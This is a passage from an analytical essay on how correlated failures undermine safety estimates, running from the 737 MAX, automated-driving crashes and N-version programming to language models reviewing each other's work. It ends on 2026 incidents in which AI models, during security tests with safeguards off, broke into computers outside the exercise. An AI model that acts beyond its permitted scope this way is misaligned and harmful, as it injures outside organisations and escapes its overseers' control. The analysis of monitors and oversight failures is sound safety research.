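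Because Boeing expected the crew to respond promptly, it rated an unwanted MCAS activation as major. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out reliance on a single sensor. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, criticised the rating in their *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). According to AirInsight, the KNKT found that a major rating didn't require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. Boeing's assumption about the crew therefore reduced the analysis that might have shown the assumption was wrong.

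None of the three independence checks would obviously catch this. They are mainly for finding links between failures the analyst has combined, but Boeing had assumed the crew would respond. An analyst who leaves a late response out of the fault tree has no reason to ask whether it shares a cause with the other events.

### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested how pilots responded in an engineering simulator by moving the simulated stabiliser at the same speed and for the same length of time as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier control forces and could tell that the nose was going down.

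Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX did not include a false sensor reading, so the stick shaker stayed off and no airspeed or altitude alerts appeared. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate pilots' response to the stabilizer movement regardless of its cause. The safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed also omitted the alerts.

The tests could therefore show only how pilots respond to a nose-down command by itself, but the assessment required evidence of how they respond when a false reading causes both the command and distracting alerts. A company can make the same mistake when it tests human review of an AI agent by inserting a bad action into otherwise normal work. If a corrupted record would cause the bad action in practice, the reviewer may be looking at that record too.

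The two investigations differ on how far the simulated stabiliser moved. Boeing told the NTSB that its pilots had assessed MCAS operating up to its maximum authority. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019) quotes the KNKT as finding that Boeing considered only a three-second activation of up to 0.81 degrees; the maximum was 2.5 degrees. The NTSB's finding about the missing alerts doesn't depend on which account is right.

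The KNKT also found that Boeing hadn't considered repeated false activations in its failure scenarios, although the Lion Air crew faced them. ThePrint, citing an NTSB submission to the Indonesian investigators, reports that Boeing's engineers did ask whether repeated activations called for a redesign, but decided against one because they expected pilots to be able to respond.

The Lion Air crew received several alerts caused by the false reading. Another alert, for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, could have helped them identify the cause. Because of a software bug, that alert worked only on aircraft with an optional feature, which Lion Air hadn't bought.

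There is good reason not to blame the accident on the assessment's simulator tests alone. The KNKT also found deficiencies in the Lion Air crew's communication and manual flying, and the NTSB stresses that its report doesn't analyse what the pilots did. KNKT investigator Nurcahyo Utomo said at a news conference, reported by Malaysiakini, that nine things had contributed, and that the accident might not have happened if any one of them had been absent. But an analyst who gave nine such factors small probabilities and multiplied them would have considered the accident practically impossible, and a second MAX crashed after a similar false reading less than five months later.

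### Changes after the crashes

Boeing's redesign relies less on pilots responding promptly. GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* reports that MCAS now activates only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to false data. Pilots can always override it with the control column. Comparing the sensors prevents one bad reading from activating MCAS, but it doesn't help if both are wrong in the same way. The single-activation limit and the pilot override still help in that case because they leave the crew with a smaller problem.

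The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure when assuming that the crew will respond promptly. It also asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had already found the existing ways of assessing human error unsatisfactory.

In its 2024 circular, the FAA still doesn't consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible. It asks manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise the warnings and can reasonably be expected to act in time, and to consider what happens if they don't. If the warnings are recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the analyst may assume the crew will act successfully. But the FAA now tells analysts that a crew's performance may depend on how many failure conditions it faces, a dependence Boeing's simulator tests didn't cover.

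## Road conditions that cause automated-driving errors

Carmakers also have to judge how often a failure will coincide with a situation that makes it dangerous. Their main standard for faults in vehicle electronics is ISO 26262. Analysts using it pair each possible malfunction, such as a loss of power steering, with a driving situation and give the resulting *hazardous event* three ratings.

| Rating | What the analyst judges | Highest class |
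|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly the event could hurt people | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | How often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous | E4: more than 10% of driving time |
| Controllability | Whether the driver or others could avoid the harm | C3: fewer than 90% of drivers could |

The ratings combine into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). A malfunction in the highest class on all three scales gets level D. If the dangerous situation takes up less than 1% of driving time, the same malfunction gets level B. The manufacturer can then develop and test the part less rigorously, and the usual limit on random hardware failures rises from 1 per 100 million hours to 1 per 10 million.

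That relaxation assumes that failures are independent of the dangerous situation. The manufacturer may accept ten times as many failures because the situation is rare, but the limit is an average over all driving. If most failures happen in that situation, the average understates the risk.

### Random faults and perception errors

*A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (Czerny, Suchala and Runyon, 2014) gives the standard's definition of exposure as being in a situation that "can be hazardous if coincident with the failure mode under analysis". "Coincident" suggests a failure that happens to occur while the vehicle is in that situation.

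Treating random hardware faults as independent of road hazards is usually reasonable. A cracked solder joint is no more likely to give way because a pedestrian is ahead. Heat, damp and vibration wear hardware out, but they rarely determine whether a failure would hurt anyone.

A perception model is the software that identifies objects from camera or other sensor data. It learns from examples, so its errors are concentrated where the images are poor or unlike those examples, as in glare, darkness or an unusual scene. Glare and darkness also make it harder for a human driver to see, so the same condition can cause a model error and make the driver less likely to catch it. Multiplying the average rate of model errors by the average rate at which drivers miss them would then understate how often both occur.

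More detailed exposure ratings could make the problem worse. Czerny and colleagues note that an accident typically needs several situations at once, and they propose rating the combination instead of a single situation. That should be more accurate for a hardware fault. But a combination is rarer than any of its parts, so adding darkness and rain to an event's description lowers its exposure. If darkness and rain cause the perception error, the analyst would rate the event as rarer in the conditions where the error is most likely.

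ISO 26262 was not designed for this kind of error, which can occur without any malfunction. A perception model can miss a pedestrian in fog when every chip is working and the code does exactly what its programmers specified. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the part of the standard that contains the ratings, covers malfunctions and excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems. Its introduction lists random hardware failures and systematic failures, which include software bugs. Like perception errors, bugs tend to appear only in particular conditions, and the standard handles them by requiring careful development, not by assigning them a failure rate.

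### Triggering conditions

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". The analyst looks for a weakness in the design or its performance, and for a *triggering condition* that turns the weakness into an error. For example, a camera system might have trouble with low contrast. A grey van against a bright, hazy sky could trigger a missed detection, and the car would fail to brake. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on whether the van has stopped in the car's lane and whether the driver responds.

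For a triggering condition T, the probability of harm is

P(T) × P(error given T) × P(harm given T and the error)

The second term is the error rate in the difficult condition. The third includes how well the driver can respond in that condition. If the triggering conditions don't overlap, the analyst can add their results. This avoids assuming independence, much as calculating the risk separately for each situation did in the first section.

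Some road conditions make model failures and deployment hazards dependent because they affect both. Fog, for example, can hide a van from the camera and also leave the driver less time to respond. Other conditions may affect only one. The van's colour may affect whether the camera detects it, but it doesn't make a collision more harmful. Ice makes a collision more likely after a late detection, but it may not affect the camera.

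The analyst must also consider how long an error lasts. Missing an object in one camera image is usually harmless if the software detects it in the next. Suppose the software misses an object in 1 image in 10, and a collision requires ten misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 1 in 10 billion. But low sun may spoil all ten images, and the probability could then be close to 1 in 10.

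Under ISO 21448, foreseeable misuse, such as a driver watching a film, can also trigger dangerous behaviour or make it harder to control. The main difficulty is listing every triggering condition, so developers have to test the dangerous scenarios they know about, search for unknown ones and keep looking after release.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components. It covers inadequate outputs from a working model as well as systematic errors and hardware faults, and it includes selecting and checking data in the safety work. For glare, a developer would have to consider whether the training and test data contain enough images with a low sun. The guidance can help the developer estimate P(error given T), but it can't provide the value itself.

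### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the car's record of the last few seconds before the crash.

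| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Judged her to be outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still, then travel along the next lane |
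| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and withheld braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It also wasn't programmed to assume that people might cross away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

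Crossing away from a crosswalk was therefore both a triggering condition for the error and what put the pedestrian in the car's way, which makes the error a context-triggered failure. Uber could have foreseen this condition, since its operators routinely met people crossing this way and practised for it in training.

Even though the software recognised the emergency late, it could still have reduced the speed of the impact. But Uber had limited its braking to 0.71 g, although the car could manage about 0.92 g on that road. When a hazard required harder braking than the limit, the software did nothing for one second, so that the operator could take over or the hazard could turn out to be false. It gave no alert during that second. Uber had added the delay because it was worried about violent braking for false alarms. If the maximum permitted braking still couldn't prevent the collision after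 the delay, the software was not designed to brake that hard just to reduce the impact speed.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's set-up switched both off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming perfect sensors. The car's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

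Volvo's automatic emergency braking was available only when a person was driving, not when Uber's software was. An analyst who averaged its availability over all driving would have assumed it could catch some of the software's errors, when it could catch none. If, hypothetically, a person drove the car half the time, the dependence multiplier M for the unavailable braking would be 2.

### Was the operator's inattention independent?

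That left the operator as the main protection. According to records, her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. Her last long look down began about 6 seconds before impact and ended about 1 second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the collision or reduced its force.

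The operator's last look down began just before the software first detected the woman, so the software's errors didn't cause it. If the operator's glances were unrelated to the software's errors, about a third of those errors would have occurred while the operator was looking down, and M would have been close to 1. One trip isn't enough to check this. Operators might look up more often in visibly difficult traffic, for example, which would make M lower.

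Over a longer period, her inattention was probably linked to the software's reliability. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB cited research showing that people are worse at noticing automation failures when failures are rare, and it called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Like the relaxed supervision described in the first section, such inattention is a hazard created by the model.

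Operators can cancel out the benefit of better software by paying less attention. If developers halve the error rate and operators then look away twice as often, just as many errors will go uncaught as before. An analyst who combined the new error rate with the old figure for attention would wrongly predict half as many.

A test for independence wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake, because M can stay at 1 while operators pay less attention. If the analyst pooled equal amounts of driving from before and after the improvement, M would be about 0.9, because operators looked away less when errors were more common. The better software has prevented no accidents, even though that value looks reassuring. The analyst has to measure attention again after each substantial change in reliability.

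The operator may have been willing to break the rules however well the software drove, since she placed her phone in the car before setting off. But Uber had found 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, although it rarely reviewed the camera footage unless someone reported a problem. Even so, showing that the software's reliability caused the inattention would require comparing operators' attention as the software improved.

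Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash. A new tablet had made it easier to record events, and the change let the company run more cars. The second operator had helped watch the road, and their presence had reminded the driver to pay attention. Unlike the 737 MAX crews, who had too many alerts, the remaining operator got her only warning of the emergency 0.2 seconds before impact.

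After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and changed its software to keep an object's path history when its classification changes. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version of the software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

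### Tesla crashes in poor visibility

More recent evidence comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) since October 2024. FSD is a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise, and it perceives the road only through cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, it added a *degradation detection system*, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

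NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation in March, identifies nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. One person died, whom Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* identifies as a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact.

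Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, the detector missed the problem or warned too late, and FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the model and its safeguard failed together. Tesla has since updated the detector, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

These crashes can't be used to estimate M, because NHTSA was looking for crashes in poor visibility. Drives in which the detector gave a timely warning or the cameras still worked well enough would usually not end in a crash. The agency also thinks limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. But the crashes do show that the detector and the perception software can fail in the same conditions, plausibly because both rely on the same cameras.

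The investigation is now at the engineering-analysis stage, which often precedes a recall, but it had not established a defect when it reached that stage. It covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla which visibility conditions the detector can't recognise and how long it takes to alert the driver. The agency also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It believes drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD's vision was impaired.

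Drivers' expectations could add to the dependence. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain public statements including a post by Elon Musk, its chief executive, that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes him has less reason to take over when visibility gets worse.

### Restricting the operating conditions

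The industry usually restricts where and when an automated system may drive. Engineers call the permitted conditions the *operational design domain*, which can specify road types, geographic area, speed range and weather. If a triggering condition is outside the domain and the system never operates outside it, that condition can't cause errors.

Some of these limits are easy to enforce. Uber's software could only take control on roads the company had already mapped. Its weather limits were weaker because Uber relied on the operator to follow its ban on testing in heavy rain and snow. At Tempe, the car was within its limits. It was on a mapped route in dry weather, it was travelling at a permitted speed, and Uber allowed testing at night. The software reported no sensor faults during the trip, so a detector that checked only for degraded sensors would not have flagged a problem. Uber could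 have kept its cars off roads where people might cross, but it would first have had to recognise the danger.

Restricting automated driving during a temporary condition, such as glare, depends on a detector that recognises the condition. Suppose that when a vehicle encounters an obstacle in glare, the perception model misses the obstacle 1% of the time and the detector misses the glare 10% of the time. If the two errors are independent within glare, both occur in 0.1% of these encounters. If the detector fails every time the model does, both occur in 1%, and the detector provides no protection when the model misses an obstacle, even though it still recognises glare in 90% of encounters.

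The second case is more likely if the detector uses the same images as the model. NHTSA's questions about training data indicate that Tesla's detector is a learned model. If the detector and the perception model were both trained on few examples of airborne dust, both may do badly in it. A developer may also make a detector less sensitive to avoid false alarms, as Uber did with its emergency response. The detector will then respond later to marginal cases, or not at all.

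A detector is less likely to fail at the same time as the model if it uses different information. For example, a car could calculate the sun's direction from the time and its own position and heading, then warn of possible glare before its camera is dazzled. Radar can often detect a vehicle through fog that blocks a camera's view. But adding sensors doesn't help if they all feed the same faulty prediction software. Uber's car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and still failed to predict where the woman was going.

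Developers can test for this dependence by collecting cases in which the perception model missed an obstacle, confirmed by another sensor, and counting how often the detector had given a timely warning. NHTSA asked Tesla for the detector's overall counts of correct and missed detections, with a reply due by 12 August 2026. Those counts would show how often the detector fails, but Tesla would need to break them down by whether FSD also missed an obstacle to show how often the two fail together.

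## Errors shared by language models that check one another

Companies often have a second language model review the first one's work. As with Tesla's detector, the review's value depends on how often the reviewer fails when the first model has failed. The context hazard here is a missing check, meaning that the reviewer would approve a wrong answer. If the same tasks are hard for both models, the model failure and the missing check tend to occur together.

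Suppose the first model errs on 1 task in 100. To test the reviewer, engineers plant mistakes in the work, and the reviewer misses 1 in 20 of them. Multiplying the two rates gives one uncaught error in 2,000 tasks. But the planted mistakes may be unlike the first model's own mistakes. If the reviewer misses half of the model's own mistakes, the rate is one uncaught error in 200 tasks, and the dependence multiplier M is 10.

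### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them agree on. Engineers calculated the method's reliability by assuming that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported an experiment to test that assumption.

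Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing wouldn't filter out the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran a million more tests on all 27 versions and compared the results with those of another program they had checked extensively.

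Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, gave correct results in more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, and eight failed together in two of those. The paper's statistics imply that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in only about 126 tests, a tenth of the actual number.

Some pairs were much worse than this average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. Version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times, including on all 323 tests that version 8 failed. If their failures were independent, they would be expected to fail together 0.3 times, so M was about 1,070, the highest value possible given how often each version failed. Version 24 failed 260 times, but never on the same test as any of the Virginia programs.

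An engineer using version 20 to check version 8 might still have noticed some of the failures. Each test required 241 results, and Knight and Leveson counted a version as failing the test if any of them was wrong, so two versions could fail the same test in different ways.

The shared faults were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because the arithmetic had limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification for either fault. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs.

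The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs. They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the independence calculation predicted, but not that it was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the later evidence in *Modelling software design diversity*. They expected different versions to improve reliability somewhat, but considered the assumption of independence untenable.

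### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee had already developed a model in which such shared difficulty produces joint failures even if the teams never communicate (*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, 1985).

Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it. Two programs picked separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

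P(both fail) = average of θ² = θ̄² + Var(θ)

where θ̄ is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. This is the covariance result from the first section, with the same difficulty function for both programs. A variance can't be negative, so M is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose that 1 input in 100 causes half of all programs to fail and the other inputs cause no failures. The average failure rate is 0.5%. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 25 inputs in a million. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2,500 in a million, so M, the ratio of the two, is 100. Having separate teams write the programs doesn't prevent this, because the same inputs are hard for both teams.

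Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = θ̄_A × θ̄_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than independent ones would. In the example, if the second method's hard inputs were a completely different 1%, the two programs would never fail together. This is the theoretical argument for deliberately making the versions different, for example by requiring the teams to use different programming languages.

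Language models may also share errors because they learn from overlapping data. Two models can pick up the same false belief from that data, even about a question that isn't particularly hard.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard.

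When two models on Helm were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing randomly among the wrong options would have given 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Still, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

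The errors of more accurate models were more alike. On Helm, a regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to 74%. Sharing a developer adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face data, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, a shared developer adds 7 and a shared base architecture adds 8. Using a reviewer model from another company therefore removes only part of the overlap in errors.

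These figures aren't enough to calculate M, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong and don't show how often that happens. They matter when both models are wrong, because a reviewer that works out its own answer and compares it with the original will catch the error if the answers differ but approve it if they match.

Kim and colleagues tested this by using some of the strongest models to judge the others. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated models more accurate than itself. A company that estimates its model's failure rate with an AI judge may therefore underestimate P(F) even before multiplying it by other probabilities.

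### Joint failures in model-written code

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, repeated the N-version test with language models as the programmers. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on a fuller set of tests that included extreme inputs.

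The researchers compared the number of failures each pair of solutions shared with the number expected under independence. For example, if one solution fails 4 of 10 tests and another fails 5, they would share two failures on average if their failures were independent. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on extreme inputs.

The researchers then simulated majority votes. On average, a single solution passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five solutions did so 91% of the time. That gain was 44% of what independent solutions would have achieved, which implies a pass rate of about 95% under independence, based on these rounded figures. When all five solutions came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the gain expected under independence.

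In this study, the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. This seems to contradict what Kim and colleagues found, but they counted identical wrong answers among questions that both models got wrong, whereas Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same test, whatever the output. The studies also used different tasks and models, and neither included the strongest models of late 2026. A company can't infer from either result whether its next, more capable model will be more independent of its reviewer.

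Nogueira and colleagues also read the code of about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 faulty solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of judging a grid by overall quantities, such as its size, and ignoring how its contents were arranged. Two programs that share such a flaw can look independent on one set of tests and fail together on another.

### The claim that voting tolerates a correlation of 0.99

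Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, are much more optimistic about voting. Their system breaks a job into small steps, has several models do each step, and takes the majority answer. If five models each err 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority errs on about 0.12% of steps. With up to 13 models, Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million steps, which matches the Six Sigma target in manufacturing.

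They also give a formula for correlated errors. It treats the models as acting like a single model in a fraction ρ of cases and erring independently in the rest:

error rate = (1 − ρ) × P_ind + ρ × p

Here p is the error rate of one model, P_ind is the error rate of a majority vote of models with independent errors, and ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. According to the paper, 11 models with p = 0.05 could meet the target when ρ is about 0.99.

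The formula shows the opposite. With a correlation of only 0.01, the second term is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 500 errors per million, almost 150 times the target. The paper rearranges the formula incorrectly. If T is the target, the largest tolerable correlation is (T − P_ind) / (p − P_ind), but the paper gives (p − T) / (p − P_ind), which is one minus the correct answer.

With 11 models, even independent errors would produce 5.8 wrong majorities per million, so no positive correlation is tolerable. With 13 models, independent errors would produce about 1 per million, and the largest tolerable correlation is about 0.00005.

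Patel and colleagues put the correlation between different model families at about 0.08. With that correlation, the formula gives about 4,000 errors per million, which is about one-twelfth of a single model's 50,000 but more than 1,000 times the reported result. Other patterns of dependence with the same correlation could give a higher or lower figure.

The reported error rate of 3.4 per million can't show whether the models' errors are independent, because the paper's error rates follow from the binomial formula, which assumes independence, according to an appendix. For 13 models, that formula gives about 1 per million, not 3.4. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct errors that all the models share.

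A pairwise test could easily miss a correlation this damaging. For two models with the same error rate p,

M = 1 + ρ × (1 − p) / p

With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, M is only 1.19, and distinguishing that from 1 would take tens of thousands of trials. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently.

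### Different models reading the same faulty evidence

Models with no errors in common can still fail together if they rely on the same false information. Suppose five AI reviewers must decide whether to shut down a copy of a database, and three approvals are enough. Three of them read the same out-of-date monitoring data, which wrongly shows that nobody is using the copy. All three may approve the shutdown, even if different companies trained them.

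*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes measuring this weakness by counting the smallest number of faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. In the example, that number is one. Adding reviewers doesn't raise it if three approvals are still enough, because the original three can still approve. To raise it, the company has to give the reviewers separate sources or change the voting rule.

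The count also depends on how far back the analyst traces the evidence. If two reviewers query separate services that read from the same database, one fault in the database is enough to mislead both. An analyst who traces the evidence only as far as the services would count two. Finding a shared source can lower the count or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

By this measure, three copies of one model with separate sources can be safer than three different models that share one source. He and Yu point out that this comparison leaves out faults in the model itself. Copies of one model often failed together in the coding study, so a company would be unwise to rely on separate sources alone.

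He and Yu support their argument with proofs and simulations, not with records of real failures. Their count shows which reviewers a fault could reach, but not how many it would mislead, since a careful reviewer might notice that the monitoring data is a week old. Still, the false sensor readings in the 737 MAX crashes show that faulty data can contribute to real failures.

### Which differences reduce shared errors

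A mixed panel can be much better than a single reviewer. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) tested such a panel on 500 scenarios in which an agent proposes a change to a company's cloud systems. The reviewers came from different model families and had different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. A single reviewer approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%.

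Some of that improvement may have come from the panel's rules rather than its diversity, because certain reviewers could veto a change and riskier changes needed more support. The reviewers also shared a record of evidence that the agent proposing the change had compiled, although each could also inspect some of the system's state. He and Yu's later argument implies that a fault in that record could affect the whole panel.

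Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a difference between models that predicts fewer shared errors. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs. If two answers take up much less space compressed together than separately, they share patterns of wording and structure. The researchers then removed the part of the result that the mix of characters alone could explain.

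For all 703 pairs of models, they compared this measure with the models' wrong answers on ten separate sets of questions. Their score for shared errors is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 at its maximum. The chance level accounts for how likely the other models were to choose each wrong answer, which is a stricter standard than assuming that models choose wrong answers at random.

The score fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns to 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers had almost no effect by themselves. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy and meaning, the rank correlation between how much two models' patterns differed and their shared errors was −0.22. It was negative on all ten question sets, but clearly distinguishable from zero on only four. The relationship is modest, and choosing models by this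 measure wouldn't necessarily halve their shared errors. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

The table compares the differences that the three studies measured. Higher is better for the share of the possible gain, and lower is better for the other two measures.

| What differs | Measure | Alike | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Nogueira and colleagues) | Share of possible gain from three votes | 27% | 44% |
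| Programming language (Nogueira and colleagues) | Share of possible gain from three votes | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt (Nogueira and colleagues) | Share of possible gain from three votes | 41% | 44% |
| Developer (Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face data) | Predicted agreement when both err | 46% | 40% |
| Base architecture (Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face data) | Predicted agreement when both err | 47% | 40% |
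| Patterns in answers (Tieman and Markou) | Shared-error score | 0.167 | 0.086 |
| Meaning of answers (Tieman and Markou) | Shared-error score | 0.141 | 0.139 |

Changing only the prompt, which Bhardwaj and colleagues say is common, does little to reduce shared errors. Changing the model helps more, but the result depends on which models are paired. In the coding study, votes that combined OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 59% of the possible gain with three solutions and 69% with five. Some pairs of weak models got worse as they added votes. A company should therefore measure the errors of the pair it plans to use.

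Diversity can also reduce accuracy. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of its problems, and no combination of models did better, because weaker models can outvote a correct answer. This matters less if the second model can only stop an action. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. A weaker program could delay a train, but it couldn't overrule the other program's red signal. The arrangement needs a safe way to stop, and it still fails when both programs make the same mistake.

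Engineers can go further by making the checks work in different ways. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of aircraft instruments that estimate speed or altitude by different physical principles. For an AI agent that deletes files, a company could have a different model review each deletion, give that model a separate record of which files are in use, and have ordinary software block any deletion without a recent backup. The backup rule would still work if both models misjudged a file, as long as it didn't rely on either model to report whether the backup existed.

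## The 2026 breaches during AI security tests

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. To measure a new model's full ability to attack computer systems, AI companies turn off some of the safeguards they use in their products and rely on a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to limit what an AI agent can reach. The model failure was an attack on a system outside the exercise, and the main context hazard was a route from the sandbox to the internet.

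Missing safeguards are also a context hazard, which companies create deliberately in the same tests that ask a model to attack something. Both companies turned off their classifiers, the automated filters that block hacking and other misuse. OpenAI also left out its products' standing instructions and the second model that reviews an agent's riskier actions. After the breach, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software from its products. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall by more than 99%.

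If 1 run in 100 has no safeguards, and such runs fail 100 times as often as the rest, they produce about half of all failures, and the dependence multiplier M is about 50. Uber's test car had a similar weakness, since Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

### An open network and a prompt that denied it

Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

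All four incidents happened in exercises built by one outside contractor, Irregular. In each, the model had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company noticed until July.

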